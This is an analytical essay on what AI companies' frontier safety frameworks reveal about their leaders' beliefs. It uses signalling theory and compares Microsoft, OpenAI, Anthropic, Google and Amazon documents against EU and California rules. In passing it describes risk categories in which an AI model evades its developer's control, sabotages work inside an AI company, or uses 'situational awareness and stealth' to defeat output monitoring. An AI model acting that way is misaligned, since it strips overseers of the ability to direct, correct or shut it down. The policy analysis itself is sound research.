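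Sometimes the sender prefers to reveal nothing to anyone. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for a promotion, each of whom will stay at the firm as long as she thinks she has a reasonable chance. If he reveals his choice, the other candidate will leave, so he keeps it secret and both stay. An AI company may be in a similar position if investors assume by default that the risks are manageable while safety researchers assume that the leaders are worried. Any definite statement would disappoint one group. A bland framework would therefore suit the company, and a reader could not infer from it which group was right.

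### Messages that cost something

Pooling breaks down if sending the message costs too much for people who don't hold the belief. Michael Spence's 1973 paper on the job market is the standard account. In his example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's wage by 1. The more productive workers get the education because it costs them 0.75, and the less productive workers don't because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can now tell the two groups apart, even if the workers learned nothing.

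A costly signal reveals what its sender believes only if it is worth the cost to senders who hold that belief and not to those who don't. Suppose two executives could each earn $100 million by releasing a model now instead of in six months. One thinks an early release adds no risk. The other thinks it would do harm that he would pay $150 million to avoid. Only the second waits, so his waiting reveals something about his beliefs. But if a reputation for caution is worth $200 million to each of them, both wait, and the delay no longer shows which one thinks an early release is harmful.

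In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if he backs down or fails to deliver, and they distinguish four types. The examples below are those for private companies in CSET's table.

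| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If he breaks a public commitment | Releasing key information about a model's training data, performance and dangerous capabilities |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investing in trusted hosting services and testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Committing to real-time incident monitoring and common standards for incident data |
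| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can offset the cost | Publishing impact assessments and internal audit results |

A safety framework mostly limits what a company can do later, and the limit is stronger where a state can fine the company for breaking the framework than where the company has only made a promise at the Seoul summit.

CSET's definition of a costly signal requires that a company would suffer for backing down. That makes the company's promise more credible, but it doesn't establish why the company made it. Suppose a framework commits a company to halt when a model reaches a capability threshold. An executive who is sure that no model will ever reach it gives up the least by signing, while one who expects to reach it next year gives up much more. Readers can't tell how much an executive gave up unless they know how soon that executive expected to reach the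 threshold.

CSET compared two attempts by AI companies to go beyond public statements. One was the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. CSET found that researchers interested in those risks received the card well, but that it was less successful as a broader sign of commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. That release was a low-key "research preview" of an older model that OpenAI's customers already had. ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

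Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes CSET's conclusion that Anthropic was showing it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. CSET classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue that it could not recover later.

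The contrast is useful, but it doesn't isolate sincerity, because it compares one company's document with another company's act, and the act had other possible explanations. A young company might wait because its product isn't ready or because it can't afford to serve many users. CSET's study also wasn't entirely detached, since Toner sat on OpenAI's board when it appeared. According to Fortune (2024), she later claimed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had responded to the paper by lying to other directors to get her removed. The Decoder, summarising a New Yorker report, writes that Altman called his approach ham-fisted but not manipulative.

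The Claude delay also becomes weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe as time passes. The Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* summarises a critic's argument that they gave investors and staff the impression they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then later released models the company described as at the frontier. This doesn't prove the original delay was insincere. They could have changed their minds, or decided that the reasons for waiting no longer applied once rivals had released comparable products. *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 while publishing a 244-page system card for it.

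OpenAI's experience shows that companies don't control which of their acts outsiders treat as evidence. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes this point about AI developers in general. She argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from those that don't.

### When silence is informative

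If a framework doesn't mention a risk, readers may suspect that the company's leaders don't take it seriously, or that they do but would rather not discuss it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described precisely when people can draw conclusions from silence. They assumed that a sender can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify any disclosure.

Suppose five companies have tested how often their models refuse dangerous requests, and the results are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. If all five keep quiet, customers assume each one scores the average, 70%. The companies with 90% and 80% would do better to publish. Once they have, the average among the silent companies is 60%, so the company with 70% publishes too. The remaining two average 55%, so the company with 60% publishes. Customers can then work out that the last company has the worst result. Economists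 call this process unravelling.

The unravelling argument needs strong assumptions, such as that customers know every company has a result. Suppose instead that only half of companies have run the test and customers can't tell which. A company might then be silent only because it has no result. If companies that scored 70% or more publish and the others stay quiet, customers should expect an average of about 66% from a silent company. A company that scored 60% is therefore better off staying silent, so the unravelling stops.

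Publishing must also do the company little harm. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that disclosing the information needed to show that an AI developer is not a danger to others may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. A company with excellent results might keep them secret for those reasons. Readers must also notice the omission, and the company must know which disclosures readers would welcome. In the refusal example everyone prefers a higher number, but a statement that the chief executive is worried about loss of control could attract a researcher and frighten an investor.

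The biggest problem with inferring executives' beliefs is verification. A company can show an auditor its test results, its safety research budget or the minutes of a meeting, but it can't prove what its chief executive thinks. An unworried executive can claim to be worried, so the claim alone doesn't distinguish him from a worried one, and the unravelling argument doesn't apply. Silence about a test that the company is known to have run is therefore much better evidence than silence about an opinion.

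### How far one sentence should move a reader

The theory so far describes when a message can be informative. Readers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a particular message should change their minds. The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out 30% confident that a company's leader takes loss of control seriously. The company then publishes a voluntary framework that mentions the risk. The reader thinks a framework would do so with probability 0.7 if the leader takes the risk seriously and 0.2 if he doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The updated probability is:

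(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 60%

Now suppose a law requires frameworks to cover the risk. Almost every company mentions it, with probability 0.98 if the leader takes it seriously and 0.95 if he doesn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.03:

(0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.294 / 0.959 ≈ 31%

The same sentence could appear in both frameworks, but in the first it would double the reader's confidence and in the second it would barely change it. The date of a passage therefore matters when a company revises its framework, as Microsoft did with its 2026 additions. A later law doesn't weaken older evidence, so if the company had mentioned the risk voluntarily before the law existed, the reader would still be about 60% confident.

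Leaving out a risk can be informative whether disclosure is voluntary or required by law. With the same figures, an omission would lower the reader's confidence from 30% to about 14% if the framework was voluntary, and to about 15% if the law required the risk to be included. But the second result depends on the difference between two very small probabilities, 0.02 and 0.05, which nobody could estimate very reliably. A category might be missing just because the lawyers read the statute differently.

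The reader also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the company repeats the sentence in next year's voluntary framework and the reader multiplies by 3.5 again, her confidence rises to 84%. That would be correct only if the second decision to include the sentence were independent of the first, given what the leader believes. Companies normally revise an existing document, so the ratio for the repetition is probably close to 1. The same applies when a second company copies its categories from the first.

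Choosing the probabilities is the difficult part. Someone who thinks that unworried leaders would mention loss of control 60% of the time, to attract researchers or please a government, should use a ratio of 0.7 to 0.6. The voluntary mention then raises her estimate that the leaders are worried from 30% to only 33%. People who disagree about what a framework reveals often do so because they disagree about how likely unworried leaders would be to write the same thing.

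### How well the models fit frameworks

Frameworks are not pure cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate the distinction with an example from accounting. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms could have cut their taxes by switching to an accounting convention that reported lower profits, but they were reluctant to do it, perhaps because they wanted the stock market to think their profits were high. Their reports were not cheap talk, because the tax bill depended directly on the number reported and not just on what the tax authority believed. Similarly, the wording of a framework that California can enforce affects what the company must do and might have to pay, whatever anyone believes about its leaders.

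Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In his model, the sender can lie, but at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Senders still inflate their claims, and those at the top of the range all send the same highest message. This seems to describe reasonably well how companies write about their own governance, since nearly all of them call their processes robust and comprehensive. The model fits the conditional promises in a framework less well, because a promise to add safeguards at a threshold is neither true nor false when the company makes it, so the cost of lying doesn't apply.

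The leader in Crawford and Sobel's model also has a simpler job than a real executive. He knows a single number and writes his own message. A real executive's belief about risk has several parts, and a policy team may draft the framework without ever asking him about them. But people are probably more honest than these models imply. Farrell and Rabin note that experimental subjects who bargained with cheap talk did better than would be theoretically possible if everyone lied whenever it benefited them. Some people tell the truth even when they have a reason to lie, and presumably some executives do too.

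The worst-fitting assumption is that the reader knows which way the leader is biased. AI executives have reasons to understate the risks, since customers might leave, regulators might intervene, and plaintiffs could cite an admission in a lawsuit. They also have reasons to overstate the risks, since calling a product potentially catastrophic makes it sound powerful, and strict rules can hurt smaller competitors more than their own companies. Executives at the same company could be biased in different directions.

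His statements can still be informative despite this uncertainty, and in the uniform example the uncertainty helps. Suppose the regulator thinks a leader with a bias of 0.25 is equally likely to want her stricter or more relaxed than she would choose to be. If he can say "low" or "high", the overstating leader says "high" whenever his concern exceeds 0.25, and the understating leader says it only above 0.75. Hearing "high" raises the regulator's average estimate of his concern from 0.5 to about 0.69. If she then found out which way he leaned, his next statement would convey nothing, because a leader with a known bias of 0.25 sends the same message whatever his concern.

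## How much of the text did the rules write?

If a rule would have led a company to write the same text anyway, the text is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Readers can often check this by comparing versions of the company's framework from before and after the rule. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they can also compare the document each company publishes for regulators with the one that sets out its own policy.

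### Microsoft before and after the laws

Microsoft's first framework, from February 2025, tracked three capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomy", which means completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. A year later the company added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its change log lists these two additions first and describes the new version as a "one year update following finalization of the EU Code of Practice" and the New York and California laws.

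Their definitions are also close to the Code's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that reproduces the Code's wording, describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In Microsoft's version, a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". The Code's "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" became a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale".

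For each of the three original capabilities, Microsoft defines four risk levels, from low to critical, with a capability threshold for each. A model is at the high level for autonomy, for example, if it can do several days' worth of general human work and correct its own complex errors. These thresholds are the same in both versions. The two new capabilities have no thresholds. Microsoft writes that it is "studying and progressing methods" for addressing them and researching how to evaluate models and decide what risk is acceptable. It uses the same paragraph for both risks, changing only their names, but for manipulation it adds that its terms of use already prohibit customers from using its AI services to manipulate people.

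Microsoft promises to rate each highly capable model low, medium, high or critical on every tracked capability, and to add safeguards at the top two levels. Without thresholds for loss of control, its staff have no published basis for rating a model on it, so the new category commits Microsoft to little beyond further research.

Both versions introduce the list as capabilities "that we believe could emerge over the short-to-medium term". Taken literally, this means that by February 2026 Microsoft believed loss of control could emerge fairly soon, which it had not said a year earlier. Its executives may well have changed their minds during a year of rapid progress. But the change log offers a simpler explanation, and a drafter could easily have added the two items without reconsidering the sentence that introduces them.

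Microsoft also replaced some of its own rules with legal ones. In 2025 it promised an initial assessment of any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities" or that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2026 version instead covers models that fall under laws such as the EU AI Act, plus models that Microsoft has substantially modified. This will bring in some smaller models, because the European threshold is ten times lower. But Microsoft no longer promises to assess every model that its teams are optimizing for frontier capabilities, regardless of size or legal status.

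The company also reviews its framework less often. In 2025 it promised to discuss improvements every six months, and it now promises to do so at least every twelve. It used to repeat its in-depth capability assessments at least every six months, but now does so only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. In the change log, Microsoft attributes the slower reviews to "regulatory obligations" and the change in assessments to "emerging industry standards". It gives the same legal explanation for halving the frequency of reviews, which might suggest that its leaders had become less worried, as for adding two risk categories, which might suggest the opposite.

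Some smaller additions also fit the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Code calls for risk scenarios for each systemic risk and for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Microsoft's 2026 version adds passages on both. In it, Microsoft also promises to publish material revisions within 30 days, the same deadline as in California's law.

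### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a 2023 beta, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy as risks. OpenAI left persuasion out of version 2, which came out on 15 April 2025, and then put something very similar into a different document.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why. The company now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems it poses "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour,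 restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticised a different change but noted that the update "wasn't strictly required". Removing persuasion from the system is therefore fairly good evidence of what somebody at OpenAI wanted. It could reflect a sincere judgment that persuasion does slower and more reversible harm than a pandemic, or a wish to stop testing for something that might delay products.

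Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company says it designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". The document is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to a forthcoming model, Astra, and concluded that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

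The governance framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. Harmful manipulation has a heading but no tiers. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. It adds that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing before release. It made a similar argument for removing persuasion in 2025. The European rule put the category back into OpenAI's documents but did not obviously change the company's opinion of it.

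OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines wording from two legal texts. The first part, about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", follows the EU Code. The second, about a model evading its developer's control or doing what would be a serious crime if a human did it, comes from California's statute. The governance framework also adopts California's figures for deaths and damage. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, in the Preparedness Framework, is many times higher.

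The governance framework's top two tiers for cyber and biological risks reuse the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, often word for word. But the Preparedness Framework, which no law required, makes the more demanding commitment. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The governance framework has no such instruction. It says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

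### Anthropic's separation of law and policy

Anthropic formed a similar pair in December 2025, when it added a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain its voluntary policy, "reflecting what we believe best practices should be", even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that loosened the company's commitment to pause, gives a second reason, which is to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". According to a footnote, the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves statutory definitions like California's to the compliance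 documents.

Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy list different risks. In December 2025, Anthropic described the compliance framework as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, it had added harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). The EU Code requires that category but California's law doesn't, so Anthropic may have started with California's requirements and then extended the document to cover Europe's. The thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development, but not manipulation or cyberattacks.

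### What readers can subtract

With a pair like this, a reader can set aside whatever appears only in the compliance document, since a rule probably required it. For OpenAI, this removes harmful manipulation and leaves biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, a high bar for severity, and a promise to halt. For Anthropic, it removes manipulation and cyberattacks and leaves biological and chemical weapons, sabotage, and automated research.

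But the remainder can leave out risks that executives worry about, because a company can deal with a risk outside its framework. Anthropic, for example, describes restricting what its models will do for people looking for software vulnerabilities, and giving selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Someone who read only its voluntary policy might conclude that its leaders worry little about cyberattacks.

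A company may also drop a topic from its voluntary policy because the compliance document now covers it. That can't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion, which it did more than a year before its compliance document. It could explain later omissions, as companies get used to maintaining two texts. Setting aside what the law requires still leaves other influences on the text, because OpenAI and Anthropic also write their voluntary policies for governments, customers and potential recruits.

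Subtraction does work quite well for identifying demanding promises that appear in a company's voluntary document but not in its compliance document. No legislator wrote those promises, so somebody at the company wanted them, or at least thought they were worth having.

### When did manipulation enter Google's framework?

Google publishes a single framework, so readers have to compare its versions. Version 1.0, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, was the first to give harmful manipulation its own threshold. That was 74 days after the Commission published the EU Code, which Google has signed, and seven weeks after the AI Act's duties for these models began.

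Google gave a different explanation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) said that the new category "builds on and operationalizes research" the company had done into how generative AI manipulates people. It did not mention the Code. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

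The wording suggests that the Code mattered anyway. "Harmful manipulation" is the Code's name for the risk. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind organised its risk assessment into identification, analysis and acceptance, as in METR's Code-based template. The company promised to update the framework if its adequacy had been "materially undermined", a phrase OpenAI later used to describe its own European duties. Even the announcement by Flynn and colleagues referred to models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations", the same three verbs as in the Code.

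Still, Google's explanation accounts for why it published a threshold, and the Code alone does not. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and additional severe harm could reasonably result. Google wrote this definition itself rather than taking it from the Code. It also recommended a level of security for such a model's weights and argued against a higher one, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the same Code and published later, but neither offered a threshold.

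The two explanations are compatible. Google's researchers were probably studying manipulation already, so the company had something to write, and the Code probably affected when Google added the category and what it called it. We can't infer much about the views of Google's chief executive from either explanation.

| Document | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | No separate category | Absent |
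| Microsoft, February 2026 | Listed, no thresholds | Listed, no thresholds |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tracks AI self-improvement; related abilities are research topics | Removed (as "persuasion") |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Listed, no tiers |
| Google, September 2025 | Two "illustrative" levels | One "exploratory" level |
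| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Threshold for high-stakes sabotage | No threshold |
| Anthropic Frontier Compliance Framework | Covered | Covered by July 2026 |

The companies may have done more than their public documents show. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a fuller version, so Microsoft and OpenAI could have written tiers for manipulation that the public hasn't seen.

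### Templates and borrowed sentences

Besides laws, METR's template is another source of shared wording. METR released it in August 2025 and put it in the public domain, so any company may copy it. It is the framework of an imaginary developer, with blanks to fill in. METR drew mainly on the EU Code and secondly on its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies of twelve companies.

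A reader can learn more from how a company fills in the blanks in a template than from the text around them. For the timeline estimates that the Code requires, METR supplies a sentence with blanks for a probability and a number of months. A company that uses this sentence still has to come up with the numbers itself.

The template also helps in interpreting the missing thresholds. For cyber offence, METR proposes a tier for models that can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For loss of control it proposes two tiers, one for automated AI research and one for sabotage inside an AI company. For harmful manipulation it leaves the tier blank and tells developers to define one. METR had no product to protect, so the omission suggests that a good threshold for manipulation was hard to write in 2025. The gaps in Microsoft's and OpenAI's documents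 therefore look less like indifference. Difficulty is a weaker excuse for Microsoft's missing thresholds on loss of control, because METR had published examples six months earlier.

The companies also learn from one another, and sometimes acknowledge it. In 2025, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for choosing risks. Version 3.0 of Google's framework cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's governance framework credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies.

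Other similar passages are uncredited. In September 2025, Google DeepMind called its work on manipulation "exploratory and subject to further research", and said that it "may be substantially changed over time". In May 2026, OpenAI also called its approach to manipulation exploratory, and used the phrases "subject to further research" and "substantially changed over time". For its most dangerous level of misalignment, Google describes a model with enough "situational awareness and stealth" that monitoring its outputs "cannot detect or rule out" a serious threat to human control. OpenAI describes its highest tier for loss of control using the same two abilities and nearly the same phrase about monitoring. OpenAI's drafters may have worked from Google's text, or both companies may have used a common source.

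METR also turned what companies had done into a template, which it offered back to them. Its example tier for biological weapons refers to precautions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already taken with particular models.

The same cautious sentence in several frameworks could therefore be one drafter's sentence that other companies found convenient.

### How liability changes the wording

California's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk raises the penalty for getting some claims wrong. The claims companies still make should therefore be more trustworthy, but there should be fewer of them.

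Take a checkable claim, such as that outside experts spent a thousand hours trying to break a model's safeguards and failed. The following numbers are invented. Before the law, suppose a company would publish this claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Afterwards its lawyers are stricter, and the probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.1. A reader who starts out undecided would update like this:

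| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if the claim appears | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
| Reader's confidence if it appears | 60% | 83% |
| Reader's confidence if it does not appear | 20% | 36% |
| How often the reader sees the claim | 75% of the time | 30% of the time |

The claim is better evidence after the law, but it appears less than half as often. Leaving it out also becomes less suspicious, because a cautious lawyer might have cut a true statement. If the lawyers instead replace the claim with "we conduct robust testing as appropriate", the company can publish that whether or not the experts succeeded, so the reader learns nothing from it.

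The maximum fine of $1 million would not worry a company of Microsoft's size. An official finding that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk would be more worrying, partly because investors or injured people could use the finding in their own lawsuits.

OpenAI's two documents largely fit this reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several functions, oversees the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the governance framework needs and oversees them. The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI "will work with third-parties" to test models independently, if it decides that a release warrants this and the testing is feasible. The governance framework says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It also says that the risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which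 doesn't commit OpenAI to assessing risk throughout, although the document does commit it to testing models before deployment.

This comparison can't prove that liability caused the difference. A summary for regulators might be vaguer because a fuller policy already exists, and OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details. OpenAI also has a legal reason to put ambitious promises in that document. California requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, and OpenAI has designated the governance framework for that purpose. Breaking the promise to halt development would presumably not breach that duty, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply to what OpenAI says about the promise.

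Google has used labels to limit what it promises. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind calls its misalignment levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and says it therefore attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them. The section may be an honest account of immature science, but it also describes a serious danger without specifying when Google would stop a release because of it.

Microsoft is a partial exception. In 2025 it wrote that it would "pause development and deployment" if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. It kept the same sentence in February 2026, with California's law in force. Its lawyers had an obvious chance to soften the promise and didn't, so the 2026 version is more informative than the original. They may have accepted it because Microsoft decides what counts as "sufficiently".

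Liability mostly makes claims about tests, staff and procedures more reliable. It does least for claims about beliefs, because company records can rarely show whether those are true. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic asked for a ban on lying about compliance with a framework, which company records can also be used to check.

### Did the laws copy the companies?

A defender of the companies could object that this gets the order of events wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before any of these rules existed, and legislators used them as models. Anthropic makes this argument about California's law, which it says formalises practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". It says much of its compliance framework grew out of things it had done for years. Anthropic had also backed the bill before it became law, in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*.

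The objection is partly right. The four risks in OpenAI's 2023 framework were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The EU Code, which came later, has a very similar list: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI later dropped one item from its own list and restored it because of the Code. Someone who read only OpenAI's 2026 document would wrongly think that the whole list came from the EU.

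A match with the law is therefore a reason to check whether older versions of a company's document predate the first public draft. An earlier METR template, which drew on the third draft of the Code, already listed harmful manipulation. Companies could see the requirement coming months before July 2025, so a category that appeared shortly before the final text might still have been a response to it. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, while European drafters were preparing to require something similar, so anticipation of the Code can't explain that decision.

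The objection is also stronger for the industry as a whole than for any one company. Microsoft's first framework had no category for loss of control or manipulation, although other companies had already written about both. Legislators may have copied Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft may then have followed the legislators. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, but that is not evidence that anyone at Microsoft was worried about it.

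Another advantage of the law, Anthropic argues, is that companies can no longer abandon their commitments "quietly" when competition gets tougher. If so, the law also makes committed companies harder to recognise. Before 2026, companies chose whether to keep publishing a framework. Now California requires every large developer to publish one, so a company whose leaders would have published it anyway looks much like one whose leaders would rather have stopped.

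## What do the parts that no rule required show?

Discretionary text is the part of a framework that no rule, promise or common template required. Somebody at the company chose to write it, so it should be better evidence of belief than the rest. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's frameworks each contain a few such passages, and nearly all of them are consistent with more than one belief.

### Finding the discretionary text

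A reader can find it in four steps:

1. Date the text, and list the rules that were in force or that the company could see coming.
2. Cross out whatever those rules and the Seoul commitments demanded. If a rule demanded a threshold but not a particular level, the level stays.
3. Cross out whatever most other companies also wrote.
4. Add anything the company left out even though it had promised it, or its rivals had managed to write it. Omissions are choices too.

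The remainder shows which risks the company picked, how specific it was, what conditions release it from its commitments, and what costs it accepted.

Google's governance paragraph, for example, is excluded because a rule covers the same content. Google DeepMind writes that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities for risk across all levels of the organisation. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code commits signatories to defining, assigning and documenting those responsibilities "across all organizational levels", according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

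Amazon's threshold for biological weapons is excluded here because other companies have similar ones. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the published thresholds are mostly slight variations on one idea: whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Companies may all have written this because they believe it matters, but a reader can't use it to distinguish the beliefs of one company's leaders from those of another's.

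### What could the companies have written?

An omission is weak evidence if nobody knew how to write the missing part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check whether anyone did. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the framework never mentions it) to 100%, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

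| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of all twelve | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 28% | 23% | 21% | 54% |
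| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 25% | 21% | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the top score, 34%. The last column uses the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, so a company that copied the best existing passage for each one would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap is widest for governance, where the combined best is 75% and the median is 20%. Most companies could have explained much more clearly who decides and who checks, because others already had, so Google's 12% looks like a choice. By contrast, the best company scored 30% on the processes meant to show that a model is safe with respect to loss of control, and the median was 6%. A company that writes little about these processes may not know what to write.

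These scores don't measure how worried anyone is. SaferAI set an aspirational standard and gave credit for having a threshold, even one that was far too high. It rated Microsoft's and Google's 2025 texts, which both companies have since replaced. It also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

A high score for detail can also reflect a company's existing business. Amazon scored 74% on security for model weights, the highest of the twelve companies, after filling nearly three pages with its encryption standards and similar measures. It runs an enormous cloud business and was largely describing what it already did.

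### Why vague commitments reveal so little

According to Stelling and colleagues, most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Worried leaders could approve such phrases as readily as unworried ones, so a reader can't tell from them which kind a company has.

Suppose instead that a sentence commits the company to stop training any model that passes a named test. Perhaps 30% of worried leaders would sign that and 5% of unworried ones. That likelihood ratio of 6 would raise a reader's confidence that the leader is worried from 30% to 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a firm sentence is stronger evidence and why readers will seldom see one, since most leaders, including most of the worried ones, would refuse to sign it.

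Vagueness also prevents anyone from checking later whether a company followed its framework. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft was specific.

Vague commitments don't necessarily mean that executives are indifferent to risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain. Even a very worried executive who doesn't know what the tests will look like in two years has good reason not to promise to abide by their results.

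### Amazon's focus on misuse

Amazon published its framework in February 2025, when the Seoul commitments were the only rule it had to satisfy. They don't list risks, so Amazon was free to choose its three: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. None was new, since METR had found that policies existing by August 2024 included thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running). Amazon left out autonomous replication, in which the model itself is the threat.

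Amazon's reason for fearing automated research is more distinctive. It sets the threshold at a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks, and its examples are better CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It mentions "other severe risks" once without naming any. On this account, automated research is dangerous mainly because it gives malicious people better tools sooner. Google's framework treats the same capability as a danger to society's overall ability to manage AI, and it covers what AI systems, as well as people, might do with it.

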